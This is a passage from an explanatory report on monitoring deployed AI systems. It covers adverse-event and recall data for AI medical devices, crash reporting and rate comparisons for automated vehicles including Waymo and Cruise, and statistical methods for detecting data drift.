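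Harm was more common when people had used a device wrongly. Of the 266 reports, 18 described use problems, and 10 of those hurt a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems, a relative risk of 4.2. This difference may come more from how problems are reported than from how dangerous they are, because a maker must report a malfunction even when it hurt nobody, whereas people may mention their own mistakes only after somebody gets hurt.

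A few products supply most of the reports. In Babic and colleagues' data, the laboratory system had 319 reports and the glucose meter had 275, which together make up 63% of the total. The four product types with the most reports in their table account for 82%, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. Of 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023, only 36 had any reports in MAUDE by November 2024. Those 36 had 489 reports, of which 458 described malfunctions, 30 described injuries and one described a death.

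The totals vary from 266 to 1,401, partly because the searches cover different years and partly because the matching is unreliable. Few reports include an approval number, so searching by number finds far fewer of them than searching by name.

In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health counted 244 authorised products with no reports or recalls, in ten categories of stand-alone AI software, most of them for reading medical images. The true number of reports is probably not quite zero, because Babic and colleagues list two in one of those categories, software that flags urgent scans. It is still implausibly low, because software that looks for cancer on thousands of scans will miss some. Hardian's explanation is that neither makers nor users report the misses.

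The companies that do report then look worse than their competitors. According to Hardian Health, the maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, reported small issues more than 90 times, and none of them led to a recall. A system that sends patients' heart data and alarms to hospital staff had only two reports, but in both it had failed to deliver emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill a patient if it happened again.

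### Why a slow loss of accuracy rarely appears

Babic and colleagues give an example that does not fit the American rule on malfunctions well. A device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have the disease. The device is plainly faulty, yet no individual result is wrong, because any healthy patient could be one of the 20% expected to be healthy. A report describes one patient, so it cannot show a fault that appears only across the group.

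The same holds for yes-or-no answers. When the detection rate of the triage model in the previous section fell from 85% to 80%, no doctor could tell which misses were due to the drop. For the same reason, no one can tell from a single report that an error affects one ethnic group more than others.

Staff may also adapt to the problem without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage product so unhelpful that doctors stop looking at it. The doctors would have no reason to call this a malfunction, and the maker would have nothing to file. The number of reports could fall as a device gets worse, because fewer people rely on it. Detecting a decline in the device's performance requires the methods described in later sections, which compare many outputs with what is known about the patients.

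### One hundred reports on a sinus surgery system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports on TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 since. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injury reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both are suing.

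Reports about TruDi rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. This is a strong signal that a regulator should follow up. But nobody has published how many operations used TruDi before and after the change, and if use grew ninefold, the number of reports per operation would be the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

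Even a real increase in errors would not show that the AI caused them. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. The reports mostly concern a different function, the display of the instruments' position, which could also be wrong because of faulty tracking or a poor match between the patient and the scan. However, the new software might have disrupted the older functions. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

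Settling the question would require the number of operations with each software version, a record of whether the AI features were on, and logs of where the system placed the instruments. Some of the material in the lawsuits is under a protective order, and Reuters could not review it.

### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem than an event report, because the maker has accepted that the product needs correcting or removing. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the FDA's list of 950 AI devices to its recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, according to TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls*. Diagnostic or measurement errors led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to 44.

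About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the proportion for all devices that reached the market through the same route, 510(k) clearance. A maker can get this clearance by showing that its device is similar to one already on sale, usually without new trials on patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that the route may overlook early failures of AI. But the age of the devices could explain part of the gap. Many AI devices are recent, and by November 2024, one that the FDA cleared in 2023 had had little time for a late recall. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the short follow-up of newer devices among the study's limitations. The study also left out software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed problems fixed that way.

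Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors press them to launch early. But these companies also accounted for 98.7% of recalled units, which suggests that their products are much more widely used. Without data on how much each device is used, the two explanations are hard to separate.

Makers' explanations of their recalls suggest that many problems arise during development. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, attributes half of AI device recalls to device design or software design. This is consistent with too little testing before sale, but the evidence that limited testing leads to recalls is weak. Ren and colleagues call missing information on clinical studies one of the most significant factors in their model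 and estimate that it raises the hazard of recall by 39%, but the 95% interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. They used a lenient standard, counting a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did.

Devices with event reports were recalled more often than devices without them. Of the 691 devices, makers recalled 14 of the 36 with MAUDE reports (39%) and 26 of the other 655 (4%). In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both MAUDE and European safety notices, and 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. Vague reports also seem to be a bad sign, since nine of the 18 devices with a report coded "insufficient information" were recalled. But these comparisons don't show whether the report or the recall came first. A maker that discovers a fault may file reports, issue a notice and start a recall in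 the same month, so the association does not show that anyone could have predicted the recall from the reports.

### Collections built from press reports

No equivalent of MAUDE exists for most AI systems outside medicine, so researchers often turn to databases built from the news. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, usually news articles. Its editors decide whether each submission describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and they group all articles on one event under a single incident number. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automates much of this work. Its software scans news stories, selects those that seem to be about AI and harm, and groups them by event. The OECD separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could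 have.

Both collections therefore count events that a journalist found worth a story. Well-known companies, new technology and dramatic failures get more coverage than a missed nodule in a district hospital. A failure covered only by a local Vietnamese-language paper is also easy to miss. For TruDi, MAUDE has at least 100 separate reports that accumulated over several years, whereas a press-based collection would have had little to record before the lawsuits and the Reuters article, and might enter the whole series as one incident.

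A rising count in these collections is hard to interpret because it could reflect more failures, more use of AI, more reporters on the subject or a change in how the software clusters articles. Disproportionality ratios wouldn't help much, since a company's high share of one type of incident might only reflect what interests the press about that company. The collections are more useful for finding kinds of failure that no regulator asks about, especially with chatbots and image generators. A good news story also often includes details that MAUDE lacks, such as the name of the AI system, the sequence of events and the company's reply.

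### Changes in 2026 and proposed repairs

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to replace seven databases that together took in about 6 million reports a year. The FDA planned to move device reports out of MAUDE by the end of May. It includes devices in its description of AEMS but describes the consolidation as still in progress. AEMS publishes reports in near real time instead of quarterly, and the FDA expects it to save about $120 million over five years.

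Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) says the duty to report has not changed, although the FDA has dropped some of the codes manufacturers use. The law firm expects device data to come with sorting and charts and to go back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's public search covers about ten years. It warns companies that outsiders will find it easier to draw wrong conclusions. That concern is fair, because anyone will be able to chart rising reports without knowing how many devices are in use. Faster publication will help analysts see a cluster like TruDi's sooner, but it won't supply a missing date or show which software version was running.

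The FDA also needs staff to investigate what the system finds. Agency insiders told Reuters that the unit that assesses such software lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. The Department of Health and Human Services says the FDA is still recruiting.

Hardian Health proposes a button inside the AI product that lets a radiologist report an error with one click and connects directly to the FDA's forms. The software could attach its version number and the score it gave, which would fill some of the worst gaps in reports. The button would probably also bring in a large number of minor complaints that someone has to sort, and any attached images would raise privacy problems.

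Babic and colleagues want makers to check a device's performance every three months and tell the FDA about significant changes to its training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. This could reveal a slow decline that single reports cannot. But makers would have to decide what counts as significant, and they may not know that a hospital's patients have changed. Babic and colleagues also suggest independent investigations of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report. That would make the data more reliable but delay the reports, and a regulator is probably better off with a prompt report, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

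None of these proposals supplies the missing exposure data. Makers of AI software could often provide it at little expense, because a product that runs on a server can count the images it processes. They may resist, since the counts would show competitors how much business the makers have. Companies that run automated vehicles already record the miles driven, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate.

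## Crash reports for automated vehicles and how rates are calculated

In the United States, companies report crashes of automated vehicles under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028 and applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require a human driver to pay attention throughout.

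### What companies must report

A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. It has five days from learning of the crash if any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag went off
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only)

Less serious crashes of automated driving systems go into a monthly report due on the 15th of the following month. A crash is included if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. If another driver scratches a parked robotaxi and the damage is unlikely to exceed $1,000, the crash is not included. Level 2 systems have no monthly reports.

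The EU's AI Act ties its reporting deadlines to a likely causal link between the system and the harm. Under the American order, a company must report if the system was on and somebody alleges a crash, even in a news story or a lawsuit. The company has little to judge and doesn't have to verify anything first. Late, incomplete or false reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

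The 2025 amendment took effect on 16 June. It removed a one-day deadline for some crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and ended duplicate reports by several companies and monthly reports from companies with no crashes. In *transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised the new exemptions and the lack of action on underreporting.

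NHTSA left the order unchanged in 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, announced plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It refused to require companies to report near misses or miles driven because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The government is also preparing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

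The published crash counts therefore lack exposure data, as MAUDE's counts do. They also depend on how much each company learns about its cars' crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. This problem affects automated driving systems less, because they have many sensors and usually record their crashes in detail.

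### From a count to a rate

An event rate is the number of events divided by the exposure. Two serious crashes in 10 million miles is a rate of 0.2 per million miles. With so few crashes, chance strongly affects the rate, so it needs a confidence interval.

The usual method assumes that crashes occur independently and at a constant average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. For two crashes in 10 million miles, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which the chance of two or more crashes is 2.5%, which is 0.24 expected crashes, or 0.02 per million miles. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance of two or fewer is 2.5%, which is 7.2 expected crashes, or 0.72 per million miles.

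Human drivers in the cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 0.21 such crashes per million miles. The example fleet's true crash rate could therefore be anywhere from about one-ninth of the human rate to more than three times that rate. With 40 crashes in 200 million miles, the fleet's measured rate would still be 0.2, but the interval would narrow to 0.14–0.27.

The table shows roughly how many miles a fleet must drive before its whole interval lies below the human rate. The first three human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the last is a rounded national figure for deaths.

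| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Miles needed at half the human rate | Miles needed at 20% below the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 1 million | 4 million | 26 million |
| Air bag deployment | 1.61 | 2 million | 10 million | 60 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 18 million | 76 million | 460 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 310 million | 1.3 billion | 8 billion |

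These figures assume that the human rate is known exactly and that the fleet has exactly the number of events its true rate predicts. A fleet that happened to have more events than predicted would need more miles. Showing a reduction in deaths takes about 300 times as many miles as showing one in injuries, because deaths are about 300 times rarer. A small improvement is much harder to confirm than a large one for any type of outcome.

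### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes such a comparison possible. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
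| Air bag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. The 95% interval for three crashes runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate. The reduction varies by crash type. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 in rear-end collisions, compared with an expected 169.

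The mileage is still too low to compare automated vehicles with human drivers on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even zero deaths would not quite rule out chance.

Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The benchmark Waymo compares its cars against also involves several debatable choices. Waymo builds it from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison does not measure how safe the cars are there. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them on only one side of the comparison would distort the result.

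People also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for this by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for air bag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything understates them.

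The comparison also depends on which human drivers the benchmark includes. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo considers that comparison worthwhile but says nobody has good data on how many miles sober drivers cover. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. It ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's own rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86, so the reductions Waymo advertises for each city depend heavily on the benchmark.

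Waymo's own researchers developed the method, although journals have peer-reviewed it. Outsiders can download the data and match each crash to its report under the order, but the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so the mileage figures come from Waymo. The injury result would disappear only if the benchmark were more than five times too high. None of these objections seems large enough to account for an error of that size, though together they could change the size of the advantage.

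### Cruise's incomplete account of a crash

A crash rate also depends on companies reporting honestly. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which was the clearest sign of a software fault. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty, accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, and paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

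NHTSA still doesn't require anyone to verify crash reports independently. It rejected that idea in 2026 because verification would slow reports down, and instead checks them against police reports, press stories and complaints. These checks would probably expose a crash that a company had hidden completely, but a missing detail is harder to spot.

### The school bus recall

Other dangerous behaviour never enters the crash data because it doesn't cause a crash. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

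Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. An existing feature moved cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which caused the software to sometimes wrongly identify a waiting car as blocking the school bus, and the car moved off.

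Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars driving around a school bus on 22 September. That month an Atlanta television station showed another car doing the same, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts, and the video prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19.

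Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. A software recall like this puts the defect and the remedy on public record without requiring any car to return to a workshop.

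Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

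The violations continued, and Austin had counted 24 by mid-January (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The recall had corrected one cause of illegal passing, but in this case the software followed a human's mistaken answer.

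In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

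So the fix didn't end the problem, but it may have made it rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, far less time than has passed since the fix, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate dropped. Judging the fix would require knowing how many times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. Total mileage is a poor substitute because it keeps rising during the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

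A fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have a serious fault in a situation that makes up a tiny share of its miles. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

### What other sectors could copy

Regulators of other AI systems could adopt the order's reporting trigger, which combines an observable outcome with use of the system. For software that reads chest X-rays, a hospital might report every lung cancer diagnosed within a year of an X-ray that the software had cleared, without first deciding whether the software was to blame. The provider would also report how many X-rays each version had read. Regulators should not copy NHTSA's refusal to collect mileage, which leaves the public dependent on companies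 that choose to publish theirs.

Outcomes would be harder to observe in most other sectors. An air bag goes off immediately and the car records it, whereas a missed tumour may be found months later at another hospital. Chatbot providers can count conversations, but they often cannot see what a user did afterwards. They also have no equivalent of police crash records to show how often people are harmed after getting similar advice from a human.

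Waymo also owns every car it had to fix, and it updated them all in 12 days. A company that sells software to hundreds of hospitals may have to persuade each one to install an update, and some will still be running the faulty version when the next reports arrive.

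## Detecting drift in a system's inputs and outputs

Drift detectors check a system's inputs or outputs for signs of trouble that appear before a crash report or device report. Most don't need confirmed outcomes, so a bank or hospital can run them every day. But an alarm shows only that something has changed, and someone still has to find out whether the change matters.

### Three kinds of drift in a loan model

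Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan. Let x stand for what the bank knows about an applicant and y for the outcome, repayment or default. P(x) is the mix of applicants, P(y) is the overall shares who repay and who default, and P(y given x) is the chance of each outcome for a particular kind of applicant.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the bank knows only each applicant's income. When it built the model, 50% of applicants had high incomes, 30% had middle incomes and 20% had low incomes. The default rates in these groups were 5%, 10% and 20%, so the overall default rate was 9.5%.

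| Type of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Advertising attracts more low-income applicants, who default as often as low-income applicants did before |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Defaults double, but defaulters have the same mix of incomes as earlier defaulters, and repayers as earlier repayers |
| Concept drift | P(y given x) | Sometimes P(x) | Mortgage costs rise, and middle-income borrowers default twice as often |

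Label shift also changes the risk for each kind of applicant. If defaults double to 19% in the way the table describes, the risk rises from 20% to 36% for a low-income applicant and from 5% to 10.5% for a high-income applicant. The model still ranks applicants in the right order, but it understates the risk for all of them. The mix of applicants hardly changes, with the low-income share rising from 20% to 22%.

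Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged. The model's outputs then stay the same too, so the drift cannot be detected from inputs and outputs alone. The bank has to wait for actual defaults to detect it. The next section covers how to measure accuracy when outcomes come late.

### From reference window to alarm

A basic detector works in five steps:

1. The bank chooses a reference window, such as 1,000 applications from a period when it knew the model worked.
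2. It chooses a comparison window, such as the latest 1,000 applications.
3. It calculates a statistic, a single number for how much the two windows differ.
4. It compares the statistic with a threshold that it set in advance.
5. If the statistic is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

A fixed reference window can cause an alarm every December if people borrow differently before Christmas. A window that moves forward with the calendar avoids some of these alarms, but it can miss slow drift because each quarter looks much like the one before. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a related problem in monitors that rank each new case among all earlier ones. Cases from after a shift gradually enter the reference pool, so later ones start to look typical and the evidence of a shift weakens.

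Thresholds are not settled either. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the open problems of monitoring, and participants in their workshops asked for agreed baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review.

### The population stability index

Credit scoring has a customary statistic, the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into groups, compares each group's old and new share, and adds up the results:

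PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the income groups move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%, the calculation is:

| Group | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| Middle income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual rule of thumb, in which values below 0.1 indicate no substantial change, values from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and values above 0.25 a substantial one. Under this rule the bank would do nothing at 0.063, even though overall defaults would rise from 9.5% to 11% if each group kept its old default rate.

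These bands don't account for how much data the bank has. With 1,000 applications in each window and no real change, chance alone would give an index of about 0.004 on average, so 0.063 is clear evidence of a modest shift. With 50 applications in each window, chance alone would give about 0.08. Even a large shift can fall below a cut-off. In the 2022 simulations, one variable had an average index above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated data sets gave a value below 0.25. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for the index, which allows it to be used as a statistical test. The paper also warns that one small group can dominate the total. For example, a group that grows from 0.1% of applicants to 3% adds almost 0.1 to the index.

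A bigger weakness is that the index does not measure consequences. When defaults double through label shift, the index for income is only 0.004. The update to Lunit's chest X-ray software flagged over a third more people at the same cut-off, but the index is 0.21 with only two groups, flagged and cleared. That still counts as a "small" change, though finer score bands would give a higher figure.

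### Tests that need no groups

Sorting people into groups loses information, and the result depends on where the bank sets the group boundaries. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the raw values instead. For every possible income, it compares the share of old applicants who earn that much or less with the share of new applicants who do. The statistic is the largest gap between these shares. In the example, 20% of old applicants and 30% of new ones fall at or below the top of the low-income group, so the statistic is at least 0.10. With 1,000 applications in each window, chance produces a gap above 0.061 only one time in 20, so the test would raise an alarm where the stability index did not.

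With 100,000 applications in each window, a gap of 0.006 would be enough. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses this problem and describes a proposal to test whether a change exceeds a size the user considers important, rather than whether there is any change. With a hard limit, however, a tiny further movement can still change a population's label from "stable" to "unstable".

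The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one variable at a time. For an image or a text, an analyst usually has a neural network turn each item into a list of numbers and then compares the lists with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The method scores the similarity of two items from 0 to 1, with near neighbours close to 1, and combines three averages:

MMD² = similarity within the old data + similarity within the new data − 2 × similarity between old and new

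Suppose the average similarity between items is 0.60 within one sample, 0.62 within the other and 0.55 across the two. Adding the first two averages and subtracting twice the third gives a statistic of 0.12. To judge whether that is large, a computer pools all the items, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 999 times. If only nine of the random splits reach 0.12, the difference between the samples is unlikely to be due to chance.

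Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst trains it on half of the data and tests it on the other half, with equal numbers of old and new cases. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. If it gets 275 of 500 test cases right, the data have probably changed, because guessing would do that well only about once in 70 tries. Staff can then start by examining the cases the classifier scores as most typical of the new data.

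### Why daily testing needs a different rule

All these tests are designed to be run once. Suppose the bank tests fresh data every day at the usual 5% significance level and nothing changes. It will get a false alarm every 20 days on average, and the chance of at least one within 30 days is 79%. If it tests 50 inputs separately, it will get two or three false alarms a day, and staff will soon stop reading them. A stricter level makes false alarms rarer, but modest drift can then continue for weeks, because each test uses only that day's data and weak evidence doesn't accumulate across days.

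Sequential methods carry the evidence forward. The oldest in common use is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + z − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

Here z could be the day's average predicted default risk, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. The allowance k comes off every day so that ordinary fluctuations do not pile up. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend setting k to half the shift one wants to catch, so a bank looking for a shift of one standard deviation would use k = 0.5. With h = 4, a run might look like this:

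| Day | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 4.2 (alarm) |

Five high days in a row are very unusual, even though no single day in this run is. To catch falling values as well, the bank would run a second sum with the signs reversed.

The choice of h sets the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay, the time between the start of a problem and the alarm. The approximate figures below assume independent, normally distributed daily values.

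| h | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 days | 6 days | 17 days |
| 4 | 340 days | 8 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 930 days | 10 days | 38 days |

Raising h from 3 to 5 makes false alarms almost eight times rarer and delays detection of the larger shift by only four days. Under the same assumptions, a test applied to each day separately, with one false alarm every 340 days, would take about 25 days to detect that shift, three times as long as CUSUM.

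### Betting against "nothing has changed"

CUSUM works best when the analyst knows the normal level and spread of the data and has some idea of what shift to expect. Newer methods relax these requirements by treating monitoring as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new case at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to make money, so large winnings are evidence of drift. Statisticians call the gambler's running wealth an e-process.

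For example, the gambler can bet that each new applicant's risk score will be above the median for the bank's past applicants. The gambler's wealth grows by 20% when the score is above that median and shrinks by 20% otherwise. If nothing has changed, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected gain is zero. If 65% of new applicants are now above the old median, the gambler's wealth typically grows 100-fold after about 115 applicants.

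Under Ville's inequality, the wealth has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if there is no change. The bank can therefore check after every applicant and stop whenever it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm above 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the bank would have to wait for the wealth to reach 1,000, which typically takes about 170 applicants instead of 115.

With this guarantee, the monitor can be slow to detect drift that begins late, because the gambler usually loses money during a long quiet period. After 1,000 uneventful applicants, the original unit would typically have shrunk to about a billionth, and it would take some 500 applicants after the drift to get back to one unit. Starting a new gambler with one unit at every step fixes this. The Shiryaev–Roberts version of the method adds up everyone's wealth, and the CUSUM version follows the richest gambler. If the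 alarm goes off at 1,000 units, false alarms come on average at least 1,000 steps apart. This is a weaker guarantee than a 1% chance of ever having a false alarm, since one becomes likely over a long enough period, but the monitor no longer gets slower at detecting drift the longer it runs.

The gambler may also change the bet any time before the next case. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to monitor text and images, where nobody knows in advance what will change. In one version, a language model processes the incoming documents and generates a yes-or-no question about what might be different, and the gambler bets on the answer. The method sets fair odds by estimating what is normal from a small calibration set. The mathematical guarantee holds only in the limit as that set grows, but in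 the experiments 30 items were enough to control false alarms.

### What detectors caught in experiments

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early systematic comparison of drift detection methods. They altered two standard collections of small images in many ways, such as by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some images of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change.

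| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Best version of MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The simple tests on outputs did best overall, and they are convenient because anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs. Detection rates varied widely, though. With 10,000 images, the best method always detected strong noise but detected faint noise only 10% of the time. It detected the removal of images from one class, a form of label shift, 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

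Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a real shift, the COVID-19 pandemic, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They tracked how well a model's scores for 14 findings separated images with each finding from images without it. This measure of accuracy stayed almost flat through the first wave, but an MMD test on the images and the model's outputs together detected the shift after a delay.

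Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for drift. However, the model's steady accuracy during the pandemic does not prove that it was safe. The accuracy figure was an average over 14 findings, none of which was COVID-19 itself, and the answers counted as correct came from software that read the radiologists' reports.

Their artificial shifts also show how much data such a detector needs. When they raised the share of male patients, windows of 500 images never gave a clear signal, and windows of 4,000 gave one only after a 40% increase. Sensitivity also varied by age. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the detector to signal a shift, but for patients over 65 it took a 30% increase. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, and most of the affected patients would have gone home before the alarm.

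Zhou and colleagues tested their betting method on restaurant reviews, raising the share that mentioned the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The monitor that generated its own questions soon produced one about atmosphere, and it detected the change faster than all the others except a benchmark that used the true difference between old and new reviews. A fixed monitor was slower, even though the researchers had given it an example text about atmosphere.

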